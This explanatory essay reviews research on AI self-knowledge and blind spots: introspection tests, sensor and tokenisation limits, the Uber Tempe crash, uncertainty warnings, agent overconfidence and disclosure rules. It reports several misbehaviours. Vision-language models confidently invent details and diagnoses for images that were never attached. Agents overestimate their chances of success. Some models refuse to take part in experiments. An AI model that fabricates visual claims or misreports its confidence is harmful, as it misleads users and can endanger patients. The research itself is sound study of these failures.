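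In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined which representations a model can put into words. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* mentions a structure in Claude, the "J-space", that Anthropic has likened to the global workspace. In theories of the human mind, this is a shared store whose contents many processes can use, including speech. According to the essay, Claude can't reason across several steps without its J-space. If only part of a model's activity reaches such a store, the model could describe the store's contents accurately and still leave out the cause of an error.

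### Does a model know which model it is?

Developers change models often, so the descriptions of models in a model's training text are mostly of its predecessors. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were. He removed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name. The models could give several guesses with a probability for each.

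The models identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or tier, such as Haiku or Opus. They also judged their own ability poorly, and recent models tended to underestimate it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 estimated similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, although Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models.

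Variengien calls these quick experimental results, and they need a fuller test before anyone relies on them. A model's failure to know its own name is also weak evidence about introspection, because developers choose the name and the model has to learn it from outside, through training or a prompt, just as an observer would have to be told it.

Variengien also let the models search the web and write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from the models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released later. They had the same kind of evidence an outside tester would collect but made little use of it. Variengien suggests that the models' descriptions of themselves may be based more on what people wrote about older models than on their own behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are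 Capable Of?* (Barkan and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that current AI agents are held back by a lack of awareness of their own capabilities.

For users, the consequence is simple. A chatbot's answer to "Can you do this?" may describe a model from two years ago.

### Two readings of the evidence

On the more favourable reading, models have some narrow forms of privileged access, and these are growing. Llama's predictions reflected probabilities that were missing from its training record, and Claude sometimes named concepts that nothing in the conversation could have revealed. The two most capable models in Lindsey's experiments did best overall. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) adds evidence from models' choices rather than from what they write about themselves. Animals can show uncertainty by declining a trial, and the paper similarly tests whether a model makes good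 choices using its own confidence or a forecast of its own answer. Leading models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong signs of both abilities.

Supporters can also argue that current tests underestimate what models can report. Anthropic trains how its chatbots talk about themselves, and some older Claude models tended to refuse to take part in Lindsey's experiments. Versions trained to avoid refusals did better in some cases, though several also raised many false alarms.

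Sceptics attribute the same results to resemblance, familiarity and side effects of the experiments. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), written for the research organisation Eleos AI, reviews a year of work on concept injection. Shiller repeated earlier experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. He thinks this generally undermines the case for introspection but doesn't settle the question.

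The sceptics have the better case about a model's limits. The clearest successes involve the second letter of an answer or a concept that a researcher has inserted. None shows a model detecting that a firmly held belief is false, and the known-name signal shows that a model can seem to assess its knowledge when it is only recognising a name. The favourable results are still evidence that some reports depend on internal states, because similarity between models can't explain how Claude named an injected concept.

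A fairer test would compare how well a model and a near copy of it predict the model's mistakes. Researchers could train two versions of a model, A and B, on the same text from different random starting points. They would then train both to predict whether A's answers are right, using the same record of A's results. As in Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models, the test should use only new questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

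With 400 such questions, each version's accuracy would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. If A predicted its own results 10 points more accurately than its near copy B did, neither chance nor the similarity between the two would be a likely explanation. If they did equally well, a developer could learn as much from asking B as from asking A.

The researchers could then teach A some new facts and falsehoods, presented in the same way, without training it on questions about what it knows. If A's confidence rose equally for both, its self-reports would reflect what it had absorbed, whether or not it was true. Only a smaller rise for the falsehoods would suggest that A could detect errors in its own beliefs, perhaps because they conflicted with other things it had learned.

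Outsiders could run both tests on small open-weight models, some of which have already been trained from several different random starting points, but not on the leading commercial models, because they don't have access to those models' activations or training. Shiller argues that the leading commercial models are the most plausible candidates for real introspection and that the burden of proof now lies with the researchers who have access to them.

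## Can a system notice what its sensors and input encoding omit?

If two states of the world produce the same input, every computation on that input gives the same result for both, or the same probabilities if the computation involves chance. A model therefore can't distinguish the two states from that input, even with better training or perfect access to its own activations.

### Two paints that match

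In a simplified world, light comes in four bands: blue, green, yellow and red. A colour camera has three sensors. The red one adds up red and yellow light, the green one adds up green and yellow, and the blue one records only blue. Under a white lamp, one paint reflects 10 units of yellow light, and another reflects 10 units of red and 10 of green. Both give readings of red 10, green 10 and blue 0, so the camera cannot tell them apart. Real colour cameras have the same weakness because they also reduce a whole spectrum to three numbers.

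An additional sensor that responds only to yellow would tell the two paints apart, reading 10 for the first and 0 for the second. An action that changes the input would also work. Under a lamp that emits only yellow light, the first paint would give the same readings as before, while the second would reflect nothing and look black.

Prior knowledge helps less. If 95% of the objects with this reading carry the first paint, a system can answer "first paint" with 95% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. But it gives the same answer with the same confidence for every object with the second paint, and no rule based on the reading can have an error rate below 5%. The system could never learn from the readings alone that there are two paints, but once someone has told it about them, it can output "either paint" whenever the reading is 10, 10, 0.

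The argument applies only to information that is missing from the input. If software instead discards or ignores something the sensors recorded, the system may be able to notice the problem itself.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to intervene in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor failure.

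The software assigned each object to one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman as one.

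Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
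| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

A single position does not show whether someone is standing still or walking. Each time the software dropped the woman's earlier positions, its path predictor received the same input as if she had been standing in the road, even though the sensors had recorded her movement. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's estimate is at least possible, since the system first detected her even earlier.

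The classification errors were only part of the cause. When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second because Uber, fearing false alarms, had programmed it to do so. It was also not designed to brake hard if that would only soften an unavoidable collision. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed.

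The software did have one sign that its classes were inadequate. If it reclassifies an object several times in three seconds, the object probably fits none of its classes well. A program could count such changes and slow the car in response, though it would also brake needlessly more often.

### Letters inside tokens

Before text reaches most language models, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are strings of letters from a fixed list. In the four models that *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) examined, these lists range from about 32,000 to about 256,000 entries. A common word often gets its own token, while a longer one like "strawberry" might become "straw" and "berry". The tokeniser replaces each token with its number in the list, and the model looks up a learned set of values, called an embedding, for that number. If "berry" is entry 5,317, that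 number doesn't show that the word contains two r's.

Unlike the camera, a typical tokeniser loses no information, because different spellings produce different sequences of tokens. The letters are hidden from the model, but it can learn which letters each token contains from text that spells words out. Small models often don't learn this well. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* uses models with about 7 billion parameters because, in initial trials, models with 3 billion could not spell out tokens accurately enough.

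*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a direct remedy, which is to add information about a token's letters to its embedding. Asked how often "r" occurs in "strawberry", an ordinary model answered 2 and the altered one 3. The altered models also did better on a wider test of counting letters and finding the letter at a given position. But they did not learn to spell words backwards and kept spelling them forwards. *CharBench* (2025) also casts doubt on the idea that tokenisation explains all such errors. Mistakes in counting letters depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokeniser had split the word, so some of the difficulty lies in counting.

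A model can also change its own input. If it writes out "s, t, r, a, w" and so on before counting, each letter usually becomes a separate token, which the model reads like any other text. Or it can write a short program to count the letters exactly.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on questions that students had collected in October 2025 because leading chatbots got them wrong. Some required text of an exact length or other work with individual letters. With written reasoning but no tools, GPT-5.5 answered about 84% of the text-only questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 83%. These scores also cover logic and general knowledge, but they show that later models avoided many of the failures of late 2025. Access to tools sometimes lowered accuracy. To use a tool well on a spelling task, a model has to recognise that the task depends on letters.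 That is easy when someone asks how many r's a word has, but harder with a crossword clue, which depends on letters without asking for a count.

### Where a picture loses its details

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can lose information at several stages. Software usually shrinks a large image first. If it reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 400, one pixel replaces each block of 100 pixels, and two photographs that differ only in their small print may become identical. The argument about the paints then applies. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) attributes many of these models' errors to such preprocessing, along with unstable encoders and long inputs that spread the model's attention thinly.

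The encoder is a network that turns the image into lists of numbers for the language model. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for images that CLIP, a widely used encoder trained to match images with captions, failed to tell apart. They picked pairs of images whose encodings had a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. A similarity of 1 means that the two encodings point in the same direction. The researchers then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

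People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The models got credit for a pair only if they answered both questions correctly, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. Larger CLIP-type encoders trained on more data improved on only two of the nine kinds of detail the researchers identified. The other seven included direction, counting and viewpoint.

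A similarity of 0.95 still leaves some difference for later stages to use, but recent experiments suggest that models often don't use it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which changes to an image had little effect on a model's answer. A simple classifier given the output of the encoders in six models could tell changed images from unchanged ones with 72% to 79% accuracy. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on pictures such as a blue banana. A classifier could detect "blue" in a model's activations equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow".

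Encoders may still cause errors in other cases. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), the encoders often produced similar outputs for images of unusual and normal anatomy, though the paper does not attribute the errors to the encoders alone. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) concludes that models need both better encoding and better use of what they already encode. A developer can't tell from a wrong answer which improvement is needed.

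Current models have improved but still make mistakes on visual details. In tests by Santelmo and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 66.9% of the image questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 58.7%, and no model exceeded 60% at counting objects. There were only about 43 image questions, so the gap between the two models could be due to chance. Students chose the questions for their difficulty, so the scores are lower than they would be on ordinary pictures.

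### Answers about images that nobody sent

A model's input is different when an image is missing, so the model has the information it needs to notice. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use this information. The researchers asked 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, but attached no images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark tests, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

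When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, its invented diagnoses included many heart attacks and melanomas. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could be told they have skin cancer.

When a prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, GPT-5.1 became less accurate on most kinds of question. Asadi and colleagues think that it switched to answering more cautiously and relied less on hidden patterns in the questions. If so, the model became more cautious when told that the image was missing, but not when the image was left out without comment. The instruction to guess might also have changed the answers for other reasons.

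Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. They prove that a model that ignores images can come close to the best possible training score when the questions largely give away the answers. The difference in average penalty is

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image),

where H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the answer. Suppose the question alone makes "yes" 90% likely and the image settles the matter. Ignoring the image then costs −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33 per question, less than half of the 0.69 it would cost if both answers were equally likely. Standard training also contains no missing or mismatched images, so it never penalises an invented description of one.

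Ahmed and colleagues added such cases to the training of ten open-weight models. They paired each question with four images: the proper one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong one of a different kind. The models had to decline to answer in the last three cases. The table shows averages for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, over four training runs.

| What happened | Before training | After training |
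|---|---|---|
| Answered from a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Answered from a wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Answered from a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Declined although the image was right | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Another language model judged the answers, and a comparison with human judgements suggests that it overestimated how often the models invented details. The improvement still seems real because it appeared in all ten models, but it depended on the training examples. When the researchers added only blank images to the training data, the model declined to answer for every blank image but still answered for about 92% of the wrong images.

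A wrong image is hardest to notice when it is the same kind as the correct one, and sometimes the image alone isn't enough to reveal the mistake. If a hospital attaches another patient's chest X-ray to the question "Is there a fracture?", the X-ray still fits the question and shows no sign of the mix-up. Detecting it requires other information, such as the patient's name in the file.

### Knowing a limit and noticing it

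A written description of a limit covers a class of cases. To act on it, a system also needs a sign that the current case belongs to that class. The NTSB found that Uber trained its operators to look out for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. This knowledge gave the car's software no way to recognise such a pedestrian.

Engineers can sometimes turn a description of a system's limits into a warning or a workaround. The paint system can flag every reading of 10, 10, 0. A chatbot's developers can train it to spell out a word before counting its letters, and a few lines of ordinary code can check whether an upload contains an image. But suppose the skin clinic documents that its healing-time model is unreliable for patients with diabetes. If its records don't include diabetes, the model can't identify the patients the warning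 concerns, although a nurse who knows them can.

A system can also test itself by changing its own input. Asadi and colleagues suggest running a question with and without the image and comparing the answers. If the answers match, the image may have had no influence. The answer could still be right, since a model that answers "no fracture" without the image would often be correct. The check identifies answers that lack visual support so that someone can review them.

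Activations might provide a similar warning without a second run. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect when a model given an image answered much as it would have without one. On closely matched questions from three collections, classifiers that read one kind of activation were right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for another, which is too unreliable for a safety check when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was much higher when the classifier could compare two matched cases, but someone asking a single question has only one.

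### When a second sensor helps

A system with extra sensors needs a rule for handling disagreements between them. Suppose two obstacle detectors each miss 1% of real obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, independently. If a car brakes when either detector raises an alarm, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes needlessly in about 2% of safe situations. If it brakes only when both do, it brakes needlessly in only 0.01% of safe situations but misses about 2% of obstacles. Uber's one-second delay was a response to the same trade-off.

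The Tempe car had a second safety system, Volvo's own automatic braking, which had its own software and did not depend on Uber's classifications. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies had considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate how well the system would have performed. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving.

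Uber's radar, lidar and cameras provided redundancy only in detection, because they all fed the same classification and path prediction. An error at that stage affected the data from every sensor. Sensors can also fail together for physical reasons, as when thick fog hides an obstacle from both a camera and a lidar. Outside checkers make similarly correlated errors.

Tong and colleagues used a second image encoder, DINOv2, to find details that CLIP had missed. Combining the two encoders' output made a vision-language model better at recognizing such details. But if both encoders receive the same shrunken photograph, neither can recover small print that the shrinking removed. The system would have to go back to the original file and enlarge the part with the print.

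## Does stating a limit change what people and systems do?

Suppose a developer finds that a chatbot misreads small print in photographs and adds a warning. The warning prevents an error only if the user checks the print or other software goes back to the original file. A true statement about a limit can therefore fail to help because readers misjudge it or because nothing makes them act on it.

### What readers infer from the wording

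Chatbot users normally can't see the probabilities inside the model, so they judge its reliability from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users miss. They collected answers to multiple-choice exam questions from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and answers to trivia questions from a small version of GPT-4o. They recorded each model's confidence, using its answer probabilities for the exam questions and Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) for the trivia. They then showed people each question with the model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

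The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates had AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them recognise wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences contributes to this problem, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

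The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its confidence, by keeping only the judgements where the two agreed. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough about the subjects to replace the answers they doubted with better ones. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

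In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants each answered eight yes/no medical questions and could look things up. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the eight questions. In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the engine's responses began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

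| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine points. General hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people were no more accurate than those who had no AI. Almost everyone without the AI reported searching the web, compared with about a fifth of those who had the AI without hedges.

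The hedges were random, so they could not show which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group searched more often after a hedged response, but their accuracy was about the same on hedged and unhedged responses (76% and 74%). The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful in general. Being more careful helps when half the answers are wrong, as in this experiment. With a search engine that is right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

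Choosing words that convey the right degree of confidence is also difficult. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on it 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". The gap between those two similar phrases may be due to chance, since the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only 25 judgements per phrase. But a developer still can't assume that readers will take a phrase to mean the probability it was meant to express.

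More detailed warnings can have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues on individual words, on the relations an answer states, and on the whole answer. Cues on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. With cues on relations, people clicked fewer links, made fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI, although they did not agree with it more often. They may have treated the AI's account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking. If so, such cues would do the most harm in a blind spot, where the AI gives no warning and the user would take that as a good sign.

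### When a warning carries information

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and attaches the notice "AI can make mistakes" to all of them. The notice may correct someone who thought the chatbot was never wrong, but it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check, because it appears on right and wrong answers alike.

Bayes' rule shows what a more selective warning can add:

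odds of an error after a warning = odds before × P(warning | wrong answer) / P(warning | right answer).

When every answer carries the warning, right and wrong answers are equally likely to have it, so the odds that an answer is wrong stay at 1:9. Now suppose the chatbot attaches the warning to 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. Wrong answers are then six times as likely to carry it (60% versus 10%), so the odds that an answer with a warning is wrong rise to 6:9. That is a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 5% for an answer without a warning.

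These figures matter if they change what the user does. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and catches any error, while an unnoticed error adds ten minutes of work. Checking then saves time on average only for answers with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

| What the user checks | Minutes spent checking | Errors missed | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
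| All 1,000 answers | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 150 answers picked at random | 300 | 85 | 1,150 |
| The 150 answers with a selective warning | 300 | 40 | 700 |

If every answer carries a notice, the user has only the first three options, and the best of them is to check nothing. The selective warning saves 300 minutes but still misses 40 errors. If the warning depends on the model's own confidence, those 40 would include any confident errors.

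A useful warning must also give people a way to check the result. "Results may be inaccurate" gives the skin clinic's staff nothing to act on. They could act on "This estimate ignores diabetes, which can slow healing; ask the patient before planning the next visit." The second warning identifies the patients affected, the likely direction of the error, and someone who knows the missing fact. When a chatbot's answer is long, users must also find the doubtful part. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on such answers, treats locating an uncertainty, evaluating it and responding to it as separate steps in which users need support.

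### Agents that must decide whether to try

AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, often work without a reader who could respond to a warning, so they have to use their own estimates to decide whether to start a task, continue or ask for help.

Barkan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with programming tasks. They first asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at separating the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Claude models improved on both measures as they became more capable, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

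The researchers then offered each model a series of nine work contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it completed the task and lost $1 if it failed. To maximize expected profit, a model should accept a contract when its chance of success is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn about nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

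The models could see the results of their earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and began to make money, although it did not get better at telling which tasks it could do. Even an agent that is only slightly able to tell can profit by declining the worst offers. For example, an agent that accepts half the contracts and completes 60% of those earns 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10, or 10 cents per contract offered.

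Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too optimistic. Even after failing about half of their tasks, the models predicted success more than half of the time. They did worse because they attempted too much, like the chatbots in RadLE 2.0 that would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" more often.

Longer tasks did not reliably correct this. In a third experiment, agents fixed faults in real software and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because they slowly gained confidence even on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first two experiments, the researchers also switched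 off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chances. The results may therefore understate what current agents can do.

### Does it help to give a model its own scores?

If a model overestimates its abilities, a developer could measure them and put the results in the prompt. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 16 models. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight areas, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and called an area weak if the model scored below its own median there. The models then received 597 tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills, and could answer each part themselves or pass it on, for example to a tool or a human reviewer.

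Wang's main measure, the "confident failure rate", is the share of parts in weak areas that a model answered itself and got wrong. Despite the name, it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about weak areas | 0.600 |
| The model received its own scores | 0.605 |
| It received its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
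| An outside program enforced limits based on the scores | 0.143 |

The scores alone made no significant difference. Instructions helped somewhat, and the outside program helped far more. Wang concludes that safer agents need external constraints rather than better self-knowledge.

In Wang's experiment, the scores alone did not change behaviour, whereas Barkan and colleagues found that models act on their estimates. The difference may arise because models need an explicit rule for acting on information about a limit before it has much effect, just as people need to know what to check. A score of 35% in spatial reasoning does not indicate how serious a mistake would be or when to ask for help. Barkan's contracts stated what the model would lose by failing, and in Wang's experiment the failure rate fell once the prompt explained how to use the scores.

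The large fall in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a part that the program passes on cannot count as a failure. The rate would fall even if the person or tool receiving those parts always gave a wrong answer. In a comparison of ways to choose which parts to pass on, Wang's rule had a failure rate of zero, while rules based on the model's confidence in each answer left about 30%. But the measure counts only parts in weak areas, and Wang's rule passed on all of them, so a rate of zero was almost certain.

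The model would have failed on 61.3% of the parts the program passed on, close to its overall failure rate of 60% in weak areas. The program therefore identified weak areas, but not which questions within them the model would get wrong. The whole system's success rate is a fairer measure. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when the outside helper correctly answered half of the parts it received. Wang estimates that a helper that was right 80% of the time would have raised it by 25 points. These gains are much smaller than a 76% fall in failures suggests, and they depend on a competent helper.

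There are other reasons for caution. Wang is the sole author and works independently. In one analysis, answers to 28% of the task parts were missing because the models' online services had failed, and counting them as wrong shrank the reduction from about 73% to 56%. The paper also gives the headline reduction as 62% in one place and 76% in others. Most of the models were older, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading commercial model. Someone should repeat the test with current agents and count the helpers' errors.

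An outside rule also has the same limits as the tests it is based on. If a model is good at medicine overall but wrong about one rare drug interaction, a rule based on its medical score will let the wrong answer through.

### Model cards, system cards and the law

Developers also state limits in documents. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, its test results for different groups and conditions, and any caveats. AI companies now release their main models with longer system cards, which also cover dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them.

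A system card can link a doubt to an action. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution. Such a document is less useful to an ordinary user deciding whether to trust one answer, even if they read it. Kim, Liao and colleagues studied hedges within answers partly because users might overlook material presented separately.

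The European Union's AI Act requires some of this documentation. Under Article 13, high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring, must come with instructions for the organisations that use them. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which intended use or predictable misuse could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

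These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The word "foreseeable" extends the duty to disclose beyond what a developer has already observed. The makers of the skin classifier could foresee that patients would send in photographs taken at home, so they had to disclose that problem even though they had never tested for it. But the duty can't cover a limit that nobody has thought of and that a careful developer would have had no reason to expect. For example, the makers couldn't disclose that the classifier fails on lesions marked with a certain colour of ink if nobody suspected it.

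Requiring only disclosure could discourage testing, because a developer who finds fewer limits has fewer to report. The Act partly counters this by requiring risk management and monitoring after a system is on the market. These can reveal unknown limits, which the developer can then add to the instructions.

### Stating what was tested

A document can still help with unknown limits if it describes where the system has been tested instead of listing where it fails. This description is sometimes called a domain of validity. The clinic's might read: "Tested on 2,000 photographs of moles and melanomas on adults' arms, legs and backs, taken by clinic staff with this camera." A nurse with a photograph of the sole of a foot can see that the description doesn't cover it and send the patient to a doctor, even if nobody has discovered that the classifier misses melanomas there.

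The number of cases matters too. If the classifier's true error rate on patients over 80 were 10%, it would still get through 30 photographs without a mistake about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). If the true rate were 1%, it would get through 300 without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The observed error rate is zero in both cases, so a statement that gives only that rate omits how strong the evidence is.

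A domain of validity can also mislead, because it lists only the conditions people thought to record. If nobody thought of ink marks, a photograph with one may meet every condition in the clinic's statement. Someone must also be able to check the conditions while the system is in use. Staff can easily see which part of the body a photograph shows, but to judge whether it is "similar to the training data" they would have to rely on the unreliable detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

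Nobody can write such a list for a chatbot that accepts questions on any subject. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that the model itself produce a certificate for each question instead of an answer. The certificate names the gap in the model's knowledge, lists the concepts it would need, suggests a search query and rates its confidence that it doesn't know. This would be much more useful than "I'm not sure", provided the named gap is the real one.

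Sahoo used a model with 14 billion parameters to write 7,347 questions that combine two fields, such as biology and economics, and trained a model of the same type to produce certificates for them. On 735 new questions, 99.5% of the certificates had the right format, and they scored 0.967 out of 1 for specificity. But that score only counts how many concepts a certificate lists, relevant or not, and gives full marks for four or more.

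There is little sign that training improved the content of the text. Its average overlap in wording with reference concepts rose from 0.0421 to 0.0436 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 27 of 100 questions showed any improvement. This measure is crude because a correct description of a gap might use different words, so the content could be better than the scores suggest. The experiment mainly shows that a model can learn to fill in the form.

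The training also gave the model no reason to issue certificates selectively. All the questions were supposed to be beyond its knowledge, and the reward never penalised a certificate for a question it could have answered. A model could therefore earn full marks by issuing one for every question, but its certificates, like a notice on every answer, would not show which questions it could answer. A better test would include questions the model can answer, run the suggested searches for the rest, and check whether the documents they find lead to correct answers.
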